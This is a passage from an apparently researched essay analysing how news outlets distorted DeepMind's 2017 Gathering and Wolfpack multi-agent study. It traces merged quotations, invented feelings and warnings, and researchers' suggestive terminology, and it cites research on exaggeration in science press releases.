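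Editors could also change the story through the headline alone. Bloomberg's article ran in the Jakarta Post as *Google just found the one question it can't yet answer* (Kahn, 2017). Later in the month, Mike Loukides of the publisher O'Reilly Media wrote a sceptical column under the neutral title *Artificial intelligence: Cooperation vs. aggression* (Loukides, 2017). The World Economic Forum reran it as *AI learned to betray others. Here's why that's okay*. The word "betray" does not appear in the column, and Loukides thought we learned "nothing at all" from the experiment.

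### How three sentences became one quotation

The best evidence of who copied whom is a quotation that Leibo never gave in the form most readers saw.

Its parts appeared in two separate places in WIRED's article. About halfway through, Burgess quoted two sentences from the research paper and attributed them to it. According to the first, less aggressive policies emerge in "relatively abundant environments". The second described the "greed motivation" as "the temptation to take out a rival" and collect all the apples. Near the end, after describing Wolfpack, Burgess quoted Leibo on the possible uses of such research. Leibo then added that the model "also shows that some aspects of human-like behaviour emerge" from the environment and learning.

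ScienceAlert, HuffPost UK and the Express put Leibo's sentence first, replaced "also" with an ellipsis, and added the paper's two sentences as though he had said them to WIRED too. The resulting quote reads as if a scientist had told a reporter that the agents were behaving like humans and given greed as the example. In the paper, "greed" is only the name of a payoff inequality, but even readers who knew that would have had little reason to think of it here, because people seldom use the technical sense when talking to journalists.

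Three writers taking hasty notes are unlikely to have independently dropped the same word and rearranged the same sentences, so at least two of them probably copied the quotation from the third or from a shared source. ScienceAlert seems the most likely origin. Its writer credited Burgess by name, while the other two credited only WIRED. The Express also shares other phrases with ScienceAlert. In both, things went "smoothly" while there were enough apples "to go around", and DeepMind "opts for 'highly aggressive' strategies". However, ScienceAlert's original publication time is unknown, so this argument rests entirely on the wording.

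ScienceAlert and HuffPost UK also quoted a sentence, which WIRED had only paraphrased, about wolves protecting a carcass. At least one of their writers must therefore have looked at the paper, which also contains the words reported as Leibo's remarks.

| Version | "Human-like behaviour" | "Less aggressive policies" | "Greed motivation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED UK, Burgess, Feb 2017 | Leibo | The paper | The paper |
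| ScienceAlert, in Protothema, Feb 2017 | Leibo | Leibo | Leibo |
| HuffPost UK, Feb 2017 | Leibo | Leibo | Leibo |
| Daily Express, Martin, Feb 2017 | Leibo | Leibo | Leibo |
| IBTimes UK, undated | Not quoted | Not quoted | The researchers, in writing |

IBTimes UK got the attribution right and also quoted the paper's companion sentence on fear, which the merged versions lack. A reader who sees both sentences might notice that "greed" and "fear" are a matched pair of terms.

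IBTimes UK repeated a smaller mistake from WIRED. The paper links aggressive policies to scarcity combined with "the possibility of costly action", which Burgess explained in brackets as "not getting a reward". The phrase actually refers to tagging, which takes the victim out of the game for a while. IBTimes UK dropped the brackets and wrote that agents become aggressive when they face fewer resources and "the possibility of not getting a reward", presenting WIRED's guess as part of the finding. This also made the story about fear of losing sound more plausible, since it is easy to picture an agent as worried if it attacks because it may go unrewarded.

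The feeling attributed to the AI changed as the story passed between outlets. Burgess wrote that the AI acted aggressively when it "feels it is going to lose out". ScienceAlert wrote "when DeepMind feels like it's about to lose", using the company's name for the AI. Sean Martin at the Express wrote that DeepMind attacks when it is "in fear of losing", and the headline referred to stress instead of fear.

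### Jed Hartman's complaint

Hartman's post appeared about six hours after the Express article. It compared DeepMind's blog post, which Hartman called "interesting and factual", with the Express's coverage. Hartman summarised both games and both effects of greater capacity, and found neither effect terribly surprising. The Express had added references to the downfall of humanity, a "ruthless streak" and laser beams, along with ominous photographs, and had left out the game in which agents learned to cooperate.

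Hartman had found the article through Google News. Hartman argued that readers who know the Express may expect inflammatory stories from it, but an aggregator also shows its articles to people who don't know the paper's reputation. Readers of the reposts could also lack context about the source. On Protothema, only a link at the bottom showed that the text came from ScienceAlert, and nothing showed that part of it came from WIRED.

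Hartman's post makes the Express look more inventive than it was, because it goes directly from DeepMind's blog to the tabloid. "Highly aggressive" and the prospect of losing were both already in WIRED's headline on the 9th, and The Verge and Engadget had already called the beam a laser. ScienceAlert and HuffPost UK both opened with famous people's warnings about AI, as the Express did. Among the articles in the table, the Express was alone in omitting the hunting game and in claiming that Google had issued a warning, which DeepMind's blog post does not contain.

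### Reposts and rewrites

The two articles in Nature World News show how much the coverage depended on a writer's choice of source. The 13 February article drew on Engadget and Bloomberg. It gave the two games about equal space, reported that greater capacity led to more teamwork in Wolfpack, and included Leibo's remark that the agents had no short-term memory, though it called him "Jon".

On 13 March, Nature World News covered the same study again, this time relying mainly on ScienceAlert. The new article said the experiment had shown that DeepMind was "fully capable of expressing aggression". It replaced the merged quotation with a paraphrase, attributed to "Joel Liebo", in which a complex AI's ability to learn from its environment was a "human" quality that made way for greed and aggression. It left out the memory remark. The article still mentioned Wolfpack and concluded that AIs could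 be peaceful or aggressive depending on their environment, so the difference was one of emphasis. The two articles may have had different writers, but the phrases that changed can be traced to the sources each one used.

Excerpting distorted the story more than rewriting did. OODA Loop's brief consists of four sentences from the middle of ScienceAlert's article, starting where "sabotage, greed, and aggression set in", about larger networks attacking more in the apple game. It omits Wolfpack and the effect of scarcity, so larger networks simply seem more aggressive.

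ZME Science, another popular science site, reached a similar conclusion. Its writer quoted the blog post accurately and described both games, but presented the Gathering result as AI having "learned greed and aggressiveness". The writer then connected the result to philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything, including people, into paper clips.

Academics also replied during these weeks. REINS's *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), posted by a research group at Utrecht University on 10 February, objected to reading morality into a program that "optimises a function". Five days later the strategy scholar Ken Payne responded in Defence in Depth's *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines* (2017). Despite its tabloid-style title, the piece compares the agents' reasons for cooperating with those of humans. None of the later news stories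 described here cites either reply.

### The story returns in 2018

More than a year after the study, IFLScience published an article about it, probably on 2 April 2018, judging by the timestamp of its main image. The writer began by saying it had "been reported" that an AI adopts "highly aggressive" strategies when it feels it is about to lose. This is close to ScienceAlert's wording, so the old version of the story was evidently still circulating. The writer then argued that the paper's real subject, the evolution of cooperation, was far more interesting than aggression.

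IFLScience correctly credited the sentence on "less aggressive policies" to the study. It also printed the paper's accompanying sentence, which says that scarcity and costly action together produce aggressive policies. Nobody who had used the merged quotation had included that sentence, which states the main finding. The article also described the two ways the wolves learned to hunt together and explained the Prisoner's Dilemma.

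Six months later, a columnist seems to have borrowed from this account without keeping its caution. On 9 October 2018, Cheryl Chumley wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that DeepMind's systems "wouldn't hesitate to go aggressive and shoot to injure, stop or even kill", although no agent in Gathering can injure or kill another. Her description of two teams, Red and Blue, "armed" with virtual lasers in an environment full of green apples closely follows IFLScience's. She also dates the experiment both to "a few months ago" and to more than a year ago. The first date would fit IFLScience's April article better than the February 2017 study.

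The column leaves out Wolfpack, which IFLScience had covered in detail, and repeats the merged quotation with a further cut. A second ellipsis removes the words about costly action, so Leibo seems to move almost directly from human-like behaviour to abundance to greed. Chumley used the quotation against Hassabis, who had told an audience in London that he would be very pessimistic about the world if something like AI were not on the way. Chumley argued that an AI that acts on greed is not obviously better than the humans it is supposed to rescue.

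ScienceAlert later republished its article with a note that a version had first appeared in February 2017. It cut the opening about Hawking, changed "late last year" to "in 2016", and removed the caveat that the team had yet to publish in a peer-reviewed paper. It kept the passage in which DeepMind "feels like it's about to lose" and the merged quotation, which it still presented as something Leibo told Matt Burgess at WIRED.

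In early 2019, a member of a science fiction forum shared the article under its original headline, dropping only the word "new", and presented it as a demonstration of how AI minds "independently arrive at undesirable human behaviours like greed and aggression" (extherian, 2019).

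## Which statements in the coverage were right and which were wrong?

Most articles correctly reported the main result, that agents trained where apples were scarce fired their beams more often. They were less accurate about when this change happened, what caused it and how widely it applied. Nine claims appear repeatedly in the coverage.

| Claim | Verdict | How much the error matters |
|---|---|---|
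| Scarcity led to more firing | Right | |
| The agents turned on each other as the apples ran out | Wrong | A great deal |
| The AI felt that it was losing, or was stressed or afraid | Unsupported | A great deal |
| "DeepMind" is one AI that also plays Go and mimics voices | Wrong | More than it seems |
| Smarter AI is more aggressive | Half of the result | A great deal |
| A "costly action" means missing a reward | Wrong | Somewhat, because it hides a second cause |
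| The agents played 40 million turns | Right if a turn is a step, wrong if it is a game | Little |
| The agents killed | Wrong | Little, where the article explains the beam |
| Google issued a warning | Nothing supports it | A great deal |

### Scarce apples and dwindling apples

Jeremy Kahn wrote in the Bloomberg story that TechCentral reran that, when apples were scarce, the agents "quickly learned to attack one another". This was accurate, including the word "quickly", since Leibo and colleagues saw the differences in firing appear early in training. Gizmodo was also right that the agents became "more likely" to fire, because the researchers measured a rate and didn't report a sudden switch from peaceful to aggressive behavior.

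Other writers described the comparison as a sequence of events. Engadget wrote that the two agents were "quite peaceful at the start" and became more aggressive as "the fruit pile dwindled". ScienceAlert wrote that they turned aggressive "as soon as the apples began to dwindle". Templeton was the most explicit, writing in *Google's A.I. Can Now Simulate Human Behavior*, for the news site Inverse, that the supply of apples "is slowly decreased".

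The researchers instead chose a regrowth time for the apples, trained a pair of agents under it for 40 million steps and recorded how often the agents fired. Then they trained other agents under a different regrowth time. The regrowth time stayed the same throughout each training run.

Suppose a survey finds that people who learned to drive in a crowded city honk more than people who learned in a village. The two groups have different histories, so the survey doesn't show that a village driver starts honking when traffic gets heavy.

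Agents in Gathering may still have fired more at moments when they could see few apples, since their policies responded to the current image, but Leibo and colleagues reported no firing rates within a game. Their payoff tables suggest that agents trained with plentiful apples did not adapt this way. To fill the tables, the researchers apparently put these peaceful agents into games at every level of scarcity they tested, sometimes against agents that had learned to shoot. They describe the peaceful agent in such a pairing as one that "does not try to tag its rival", so it seems to have kept collecting apples even when few were on the grid and its rival was shooting at it.

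This error changes the meaning of the study. The experiments show that training conditions affect what an agent learns to do, and a designer can examine that effect before using the system. If agents instead turned hostile whenever supplies ran low, a system that had behaved well for years might attack without warning.

DeepMind's blog post made the mistake easy to make. Leibo and colleagues wrote that "as the number of apples is reduced", the agents learn that tagging may be better for them. The sentence leaves out who reduces the number and when, and "the agents" sounds like the same pair throughout. Even Jed Hartman, who was checking the Express against the blog post, described Gathering as a game "in which resources become scarce". Something like "agents that we trained with fewer apples learned to tag each other more often" would have prevented the misreading.

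The apples in Gathering could not run out permanently, because each one grows back after a fixed time whatever the players do. In some later games they can. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which tests agents in a shared orchard, a picked tree grows a new apple only while other apples still hang nearby, so agents that eat too much can leave themselves with less.

### Why the agents could not tell that they were losing

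Burgess wrote in WIRED that the AI acts aggressively "when it feels it is going to lose out". IBTimes UK kept "feels", and Martin, in the Express, changed the phrase to "in fear of losing". These statements could be true only if the agents could lose at Gathering and could tell when they were about to.

Gathering has no winner, because each agent's reward depends only on its own apples. Several articles wrongly described it as a contest. Gizmodo wrote that the agents had to gather "the most apples", and IFLScience wrote that they had to gather more than each other. Kahn correctly wrote that each agent had to maximise the number of apples it gathered.

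Agents competing to collect the most apples would behave differently from agents that each count only their own. In the earlier invented example where apples are plentiful, an agent that stops to tag its rival gives up 2 apples, and the rival loses 50 steps of collecting, or 10 apples. In a contest, that turns a tie into a lead of 8, so agents would have good reason to tag even when there was plenty for both. An agent that counts only its own apples is 2 worse off. Leibo and colleagues found that agents did not learn to tag when apples were very plentiful, which fits agents that count only their own apples rather than agents in a contest.

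The agents also had no way of knowing who was ahead. Each one chose its move from the current image, which showed part of the grid and no score. Leibo told Bloomberg that the agents had no short-term memory, so they could not infer anything about each other's intent. Without memory, an agent also couldn't count the apples it had collected or notice that its rival had been doing better. It couldn't tell that apples were dwindling, because it had no record of how many it had seen a moment earlier.

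Scarcity leads to firing only because the agent has learned that, with a rival in front of it, firing tends to bring in more apples than its other seven actions. WIRED's "feels" could be read as shorthand for a low estimate of future reward. The agents did have such estimates, and these would be lower where apples were scarce, but a low estimate doesn't make an agent fire. The agent takes whichever of its eight actions has the highest estimate, so if scarcity lowers all eight equally, the choice stays the same.

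The references to stress and fear have even less support, because Leibo and colleagues state that their agents have no variables directly corresponding to emotion or other psychological factors. They also mention that negative emotions turn out to promote cooperation in people. So even if the agents had been stressed, the human research cited in the paper would give no reason to expect an attack.

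The articles had no evidence for the feelings they reported. The study didn't address whether a small neural network has feelings, and none of this proves that it doesn't. Within a week of the study's release, Ken Payne made the narrower point well in Defence in Depth, writing that whether the agents fought or helped each other, their reasons were not the ones people have.

### One company, several programs

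Some of the coverage wrongly treated separate DeepMind systems as one program. Martin called DeepMind "Google's AI program" and said it was continuing a "ruthless streak" that began with Go. ScienceAlert's later version described a single program that learned "from its own memory" and beat the world's best Go players in 2016, then started to mimic human voices, and in 2017 had its willingness to cooperate tested by researchers. Nature World News also presented the program that played Go and the one that gathered apples as the same system.

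DeepMind is a company, and the agents in Gathering were separate from its programs that had a memory, played Go and produced voices. The program with a memory was the differentiable neural computer, which could store facts and look them up. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new computer can learn from its own memory* (2016) described it answering questions about a family tree or a map of the London Underground. AlphaGo played Go, and WaveNet produced the voices.

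This mistake matters because it credits the Gathering agents with the abilities they would need to know they were "about to lose." The differentiable neural computer had a memory. Google Research's *AlphaGo* explains that AlphaGo's networks could evaluate any Go position and estimate the eventual winner, so a report that AlphaGo "expected to lose" a game could have had a definite meaning. Readers who thought the same program was now collecting apples had no reason to doubt that it could tell when it was behind.

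The mix-up also makes the result sound more alarming, because it suggests that a system that had already beaten the best human Go players was now turning on its rivals. The idea of a "ruthless streak" depends on that impression. The actual finding, that a pair of tiny networks learned to fire a beam, is modest. Kahn avoided the mix-up by describing DeepMind as Alphabet's artificial intelligence unit and the Go program as something DeepMind had created.

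### Smarter, and therefore more aggressive?

In *Google's Artificial Intelligence Getting "Greedy," And "Aggressive"*, written for the site Anti-Media, Anderson (2017) asked whether AI will get "more aggressive and selfish the more intelligent it becomes" and answered that the study suggests this is possible. That answer reflects only the Gathering result, where larger networks fired more. In Wolfpack, larger networks hunted together more. Anderson described Wolfpack without mentioning network size, so readers didn't see the evidence against that answer.

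Hess's *Smarter Robots Are More Likely to Stab Each Other in the Back*, also for Inverse, has a one-sided headline, but Hess added directly below it that the robots will cooperate "in the right situation", and the article covers both games fairly. REINS, a specialist research group in Utrecht, wrote that greater complexity led to more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, which is the reverse of the actual results, and then called the reason for the difference "fairly obvious".

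Even writers who reported both games often misread a phrase about Gathering. Leibo and colleagues wrote in the blog post that more capable agents tag more often "no matter how we vary the scarcity of apples". They were comparing large networks with small ones at each level of scarcity. The Verge took the phrase to mean that the cleverer AI had decided to be "aggressive in all situations", and Hess wrote that smarter agents disabled their peers "even when they didn't need to".

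Suppose, as an invented example, that agents with small networks fire once in every hundred steps when apples are plentiful and three times when they are scarce, while agents with large networks fire twice and six times. The large-network agents fire more at both levels, but they also respond to scarcity, adding four shots per hundred steps where the small-network agents add two. In the blog post's chart, the lines for both network sizes rise as apples become scarcer.

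The same chart shows that small networks were not peaceful. ScienceAlert wrote that aggression set in "only" when the team tested more complex forms of DeepMind. Anderson went further, reporting that the less intelligent agents didn't use their beams and gathered equal numbers of apples. Leibo and colleagues reported neither. ScienceAlert had written that agents could "theoretically" end up with equal shares if they didn't use the beams, and Anderson seems to have reported this possibility as an observed result.

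Another error was to describe larger neural networks as more human. A larger network has more units of the same kind, and it is no more human than a small one. The error grew out of Kahn's sound explanation to Bloomberg's readers that neural networks in general are a kind of machine intelligence designed to mimic parts of the brain. Hess wrote that the larger networks "more closely mimic certain elements of the human brain". In the copy of Kahn's story on the trade site New Equipment Digest, a subheading described DeepMind's AI as growing more aggressive "the more human its 'brain' was".

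The best reporting on network size explained why it had opposite effects in the two games. Kahn reported the researchers' explanation that agents with smaller networks had trouble with whichever behaviour was harder to learn, which was tagging in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. This explanation gives no reason to conclude that intelligence breeds aggression. Engadget also explained the Gathering result by saying that "aiming is complicated", and The Verge added that aiming takes up time an agent could spend collecting apples.

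Engadget and The Verge correctly reported the hardest part of the study, the effect of network size, but both wrongly wrote that the agents became aggressive as the apples dwindled. The researchers trained separate agents for each level of scarcity. Only the paper makes that clear, while the explanation of network size is in the paper and partly in the blog post. The quality of the reporting therefore probably depended less on the writers' skill than on which document they read.

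### Costs, steps and killing

WIRED wrongly explained "costly action" as "not getting a reward", which leaves out one of the two causes that Leibo and colleagues studied, the time a tagged player spends out of the game. If the cost is a missed reward, "scarcity with the possibility of a costly action" means little more than scarcity. WIRED, Bloomberg, The Verge, Engadget and ScienceAlert all mentioned that tagging was temporary, but none reported that agents fired more when removals lasted longer.

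This omission matters because the missing cause doesn't fit the story about desperation. Longer removals raise the value of a successful tag and the danger of being tagged, without reducing the supply of apples. An agent that fires more under those conditions is responding to what firing achieves, and a reader who knew this might have been less ready to believe that the AI panics when food runs short.

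The coverage made fewer mistakes about the figure of 40 million. Burgess correctly wrote "in-game steps", and ScienceAlert's "turns" is loose but acceptable, because both agents act at every step. A game lasted 1,000 steps, so each pair played about 40,000 games, which fits the blog post's "many thousands of times". Anderson turned the steps into "millions of video game sessions". That could be true of the whole project if the researchers trained fifty pairs or more, but they give no total. Anderson also wrote that the researchers began to notice something curious after 40 million turns, but the differences had appeared early in training.

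No agent killed another. A tagged player left the game for a set time and then returned. Most of the articles with "kill" in the headline explained this in the text. Hess withdrew the word almost at once ("Okay, so they don't kill, per se") but used it again at the end, when considering whether a robot is "more likely to kill you".

The tagged player's return is also part of the finding, because it lets two aggressive agents take turns with the apples. If a tag were permanent, the first agent to tag the other would have the apples to itself for the rest of the game. Kahn and Hess made a smaller error when they wrote that the beam immobilises or freezes its target. The target disappears from the grid, but it can't collect apples in either case, so the error doesn't affect the rest of their stories.

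### The warning that Google did not give

The Express reported that "the search engine giant has warned" about its AI becoming aggressive in stressful situations. The only evidence in Martin's article is a passage from the blog post and the merged quotation from WIRED. The passage describes agents that coexist when there are enough apples and tag each other when there are fewer, and it contains no warning.

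The other public statements don't contain one either. The blog post ends with hopeful remarks about the uses of such models. Leibo told WIRED that the team was looking at the "fundamentals of agent cooperation", and told Bloomberg that whether agents cooperate depends strongly on their environment. The paper ends with thoughts on policy, but only about how people use shared resources.

The word "warning" may have come from a reference to Stephen Hawking. ScienceAlert's original article, as copied by Protothema, began with the statement that Hawking had "issued a warning" about AI, and the Express article shares several phrases with it. If Martin worked from ScienceAlert's article, the Express could have attributed Hawking's warning to Google. There is no direct evidence for this, and it is just as plausible that an editor chose the word to make the headline stronger.

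This error probably did more than any other to make the story seem important. A warning from the company that built the system sounds like an admission, and readers have good reason to take it more seriously than a columnist's opinion, since companies seldom volunteer bad news about their own products.

### What remains of the lesson about competing systems

Several articles concluded that if we put AI systems with competing objectives in charge of things, we need to design them to cooperate. ScienceAlert's example was traffic lights that try to slow cars down and driverless cars that look for the fastest route. Engadget's was one AI managing a city's traffic while another tries to cut the state's carbon emissions. The Verge wrote that part of the challenge will be "making sure the right rules are in place".

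Much of the coverage was right despite these errors. Leibo and colleagues used the same kind of self-interested learner in both games, and changing the rules changed how much the agents cooperated. That supports IFLScience's cautious conclusion that one can't assume an AI will be cooperative or competitive with other systems, even if its objective is simple. We can't estimate from two small grid games how often real systems would get in each other's way, but the games do show that agents can learn to do so without being programmed to.

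The examples, however, are a little off. The traffic lights and cars in ScienceAlert's example have different goals, but the agents in Gathering had the same goal. Each was trying to collect apples for itself, and there weren't enough. A closer example would be two delivery companies that use the same routing program and send their vans to the same loading bay. Checking on paper that the systems' goals are compatible would not reveal the problem.

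ScienceAlert also undermined its own lesson by writing that aggression "netted them the most favourable result" in Gathering. If fighting had been best for both agents, better design could not have improved their results. But in most of the settings that produced a social dilemma, the payoffs were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so two agents that attack each other each get fewer apples than two that don't. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes aggression as wasting time and reducing the total.

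Some of the coverage also confused what the research was for. Leibo's traffic example for WIRED was about prediction. A planner could test the effect of a new traffic light in a model first, with learning agents in place of drivers. The Verge and Engadget wrote about AI that runs the traffic. DeepMind was interested in that too, since Kahn reported that the work would help it design agents that can work together. But modelling how drivers adapt raises different worries from letting AI control the lights, and the articles mostly discussed the worries about AI control.

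The lesson is weaker when extended to human safety. In Fortune, Morris inferred from agents tagging each other that robots would harm a person in their way. ScienceAlert concluded that AI systems won't automatically have "our interests at heart". That may well be true, but neither game included a person, and the agents received no reward for treating others well or badly. Morris's stronger point was that designers can give learning systems guidelines that override their narrowest goals, so future robots need not be pure maximisers.

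The Verge's "right rules" are necessary, but the study suggests they may not be enough. In Wolfpack, small and large networks played under the same rules and for the same rewards, but the small ones hunted alone more often. Cooperation was rewarded, but it was harder to learn than hunting alone. A designer who generously rewards cooperation would still have to check that the agents can learn it.

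A designer would also have to look for failures in which no agent fires at another. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* uses a second game, Cleanup, in which apples grow only if the agents keep a river clean. An agent loses a point for cleaning, but everyone benefits, so a selfish agent does best by leaving the cleaning to the others. If they all do so, waste builds up in the river and the apples stop growing.

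## Did the researchers' own wording invite the headlines?

The researchers' wording partly invited the headlines. The terms "highly aggressive", "greed", "fear" and "cognitive capacity" all came from the research paper. The researchers defined these terms narrowly but sometimes used them in their ordinary senses, and they left the definitions out of the blog post that many reporters relied on. The idea that an agent felt stressed or sensed it was losing did not come from the researchers.

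### What the words meant and where the meanings disappeared

| Wording | Meaning in the paper | In the blog post | In the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Highly aggressive" | Firing the beam often, compared with other trained policies | Absent, though a chart shows "aggressiveness" | Widely quoted, usually without the definition |
| "Greed" | Exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it | Absent | Quoted as a motive |
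| "Fear" | Mutual defection pays more than being exploited | Absent | Mostly absent, though IBTimes UK quoted the paper's sentence on it |
| "Cognitive capacity" | The number of hidden units in the network | In the opening summary, undefined | Became "intelligence" |
| "Peacefully coexist" | No formal definition; the paper has "peacefully collecting apples" | Used for agents with plenty of apples | Became a preference or a temperament |
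| "Selfish" | The paper has "self-interested": each agent learns only from its own reward | "Selfish agents", undefined | "Just as selfish as humans", in TechRadar's headline |

The meaning of "cognitive capacity" changed in two small steps, from a number of hidden units to an ability, and then to intelligence. In the paper, Leibo and colleagues wrote that the number of hidden units "may be interpreted as" the agents' cognitive capacity. In the blog post, they dropped the hidden units and wrote of agents with "the capacity to implement more complex strategies". Only the chart still referred to small and large networks. The Bloomberg story that TechCentral reran called them "more intelligent agents" that drew on larger neural networks.

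Reporters changed "peacefully coexist" less, but Bloomberg reported in the same story that agents with abundant apples "preferred" to coexist, and HuffPost UK wrote that they "played fair". An agent that gains nothing by firing will leave its rival alone even if it has no concept of fairness.

The researchers used "greed" and "fear" loosely. They introduced both as inequalities between payoffs, but beside the example tables they wrote that players of the Prisoner's Dilemma are "motivated to defect out of both greed and fear". They also wrote of "the greed motivation" and "the fear motivation" when discussing Gathering. The agents never saw a payoff table, so no inequality in it could have been their motive. Unlike Kitts and colleagues, Leibo and colleagues didn't warn readers beside these words that they weren't describing a mental process. A journalist who took "greed motivation" to mean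 a motive was therefore reading the phrase literally.

### From a firing rate to an aggressive AI

The researchers counted shots and labelled the result "beam-use rate (aggressiveness)" in their charts. The label implies that frequent firing is a kind of aggression, but the charts can't show whether that is true.

They then described some policies as "highly aggressive" without reporting how high the rate of firing had to be to qualify. Suppose, using invented figures, that one group of agents fires on 2% of steps and another on 6%. "Highly aggressive" is a fair way to distinguish the second group in the paper, where readers can see both. But someone who saw only the phrase in a headline probably wouldn't picture an agent that doesn't fire on 94% of steps.

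Up to this point, "aggressive" described policies. The same learning program also produced peaceful policies when apples were plentiful, so aggressiveness was a result of training, not a trait of the program. HuffPost UK wrote that "advanced neural networks" become "highly aggressive" in competition, which makes it sound like a trait of the machine. The article mentioned the shortage of apples a paragraph later, but the headline left it out and gave the AI a desire, saying it turned aggressive "to get what it wants".

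The quotation marks around the phrase probably helped it spread, because readers could see that the words were the scientists' own. HuffPost UK and ScienceAlert both described the beam, but neither explained that "aggressive" referred to how often an agent fired it.

Even the suggestion of a purpose has some basis in the paper. Leibo and colleagues define an aggressive policy as one "involving frequent attempts to tag rival players", and add that the opportunity to take all the apples motivates it. An attempt implies an aim, but the beam-use rate doesn't measure aims, because it also counts stray and random shots. The researchers were therefore already using "aggressive" to mean more than they had measured before any journalist saw the paper.

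### The objection to suggestive names

AI researchers had been arguing about this habit for forty years. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked what he called "wishful mnemonics". Paine (2009), in a blog post of the same title about McDermott's paper, explains these as names that describe what a programmer would like a program to do instead of what it does.

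In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes McDermott's main example, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott says this researcher is assuming what needs to be proved, and may mislead "a lot of people, most prominently himself". He suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, recounts another of his examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the labels HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. The program seems to contain much less knowledge when the second label is renamed G1073.

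The 2017 study's main findings can be restated with neutral labels. If G1 is the rate of beam use and G2 is the rate of lone captures in Wolfpack, agents trained with scarce apples have a higher G1, and larger networks go with a higher G1 and a lower G2. The relabeling also doesn't affect the explanation that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples.

Leibo and colleagues also drew a wider conclusion in their abstract, writing that the experiments show how "conflict can emerge from competition over shared resources". A rise in G1 shows this only if firing a beam is enough like conflict. The researchers argue that it is, because the beam shuts a rival out of a resource that both players use and, where the game poses a dilemma, the payoffs usually match a Prisoner's Dilemma. That is a reasonable case for treating the game as a very simple model of conflict.

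The term "cognitive capacity" is harder to justify. The researchers compared two network sizes in two games and gave no other reason to treat the number of hidden units as a measure of cognition. This is also the term that led most directly to the claim that smarter AI is more aggressive.

McDermott's objection applies less well to "aggressiveness" than to "UNDERSTAND". Calling a program "UNDERSTAND" implies an ability that it may lack, whereas the agents in Gathering did fire beams and remove each other. It is still an open question which human word, if any, suits that behaviour.

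Lipton and Steinhardt made a similar complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They use "suggestive definitions" to describe new technical terms whose everyday meanings carry connotations that nobody has argued for. Their examples include "curiosity" and "fear" as names for techniques, and "thought vectors" as a name for part of a model. They also mention research on fairness, where words such as "discrimination" can stand for simple statistics. This may lead policymakers to underestimate how hard it is to build ethical aims into software.

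By this definition, "aggressiveness" and "cognitive capacity" are suggestive, because the researchers attached both to quantities that already had plain names. But Leibo and colleagues took their "greed" and "fear" inequalities from a 2002 paper by Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, and other game theorists used the same words. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later researchers will confuse some readers whether they keep it or replace it. DeepMind's researchers inherited that problem, though they could have added a sentence explaining the terms.

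Mitchell's examples of misleading shorthand include remarks by DeepMind's own staff. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, described a match in which "AlphaGo thought it would win" only near the end. That is reasonable shorthand for AlphaGo's estimate of its chances, but the agents in Gathering made no such estimate. WIRED's line about an AI that "feels like it's going to lose" resembles how DeepMind staff talked about AlphaGo, their best-known program. There is no evidence that the reporter had Silver's remark in mind, but the reporter could easily have assumed that the Gathering agents also estimated their chances.

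### The case for the researchers

A careful reader of the paper should understand what "aggressiveness" measures, because the researchers put the word next to "beam-use rate" in the text and charts.

Lipton and Steinhardt accept that a properly qualified comparison can be a source of ideas, and they don't want to remove all suggestive language from research. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a method for training neural networks, for keeping its speculation about sexual reproduction in a separate section on motivation. Leibo and colleagues similarly put their comparison with social psychology in its own passage and stated its limits.

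The human terms also helped connect the results to human behavior. Leibo and colleagues were trying to model human social dilemmas, and they listed "agent-based social simulation" among the paper's keywords. A traffic engineer might similarly label some simulated drivers "impatient" because they pull out into short gaps. The label helps her compare the simulation with real roads, and nobody takes it to mean that the computer feels impatient. If the paper had referred only to G1 and G2, a social scientist would have struggled to see why the results mattered.

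The researchers' vocabulary was also much older than their study. Game theorists had long written about cooperating and defecting, and biologists had also borrowed moral words. Leibo and colleagues cite one example, Robert Trivers's 1971 paper on "reciprocal altruism".

This is a good defence of the paper, but a weaker one of what the researchers told the public. The blog post has no equivalent of the paper's passage on social psychology, and it gives readers no definition of the "aggressiveness" shown on the chart.

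Leibo told WIRED that the model shows "some aspects of human-like behaviour" emerging from the environment and learning, which also needed a qualification. He was probably making a point modellers often make, that simple learners in the right surroundings can reproduce a pattern known from people. But the three experiments involved no human players, so the likeness rests on analogy, and a newspaper reader could easily take "human-like" as a description of the machine.

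Leibo was more careful in his e-mail to Bloomberg about the agents' lack of memory, but the comment about human-like behaviour travelled much further.

### How often does exaggeration start with the scientists?

Research on health news suggests that researchers' own wording often does invite the headlines. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and the 668 resulting news stories.

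They looked for three kinds of exaggeration relative to the journal article: more direct advice to readers, stronger claims about cause and effect, and bolder conclusions about people from research on animals, cells or simulations. If a study found only that people under stress drank more wine, "stress makes people drink wine" counted as exaggeration.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news with it, when the release had it | Share of news with it, when the release did not |
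|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues also express these gaps as odds ratios. For cause and effect, 81% means about 4.3 exaggerated stories for every accurate one and 18% means about 0.2, so the odds ratio is roughly 20. The ratio was 6.5 for advice and 56 for conclusions about people, though the last figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 15 to 211).

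None of this proves that press releases cause exaggerated news. Sumner and colleagues point out that something in the journal article might lead press officers and journalists to the same exaggeration independently. Sumner's team still assigns most of the responsibility to the scientists, who usually help draft press releases and approve them.

The exaggeration didn't seem to attract much extra coverage. Of the press releases that exaggerated cause and effect, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of those that didn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also didn't find that caveats reduced coverage.

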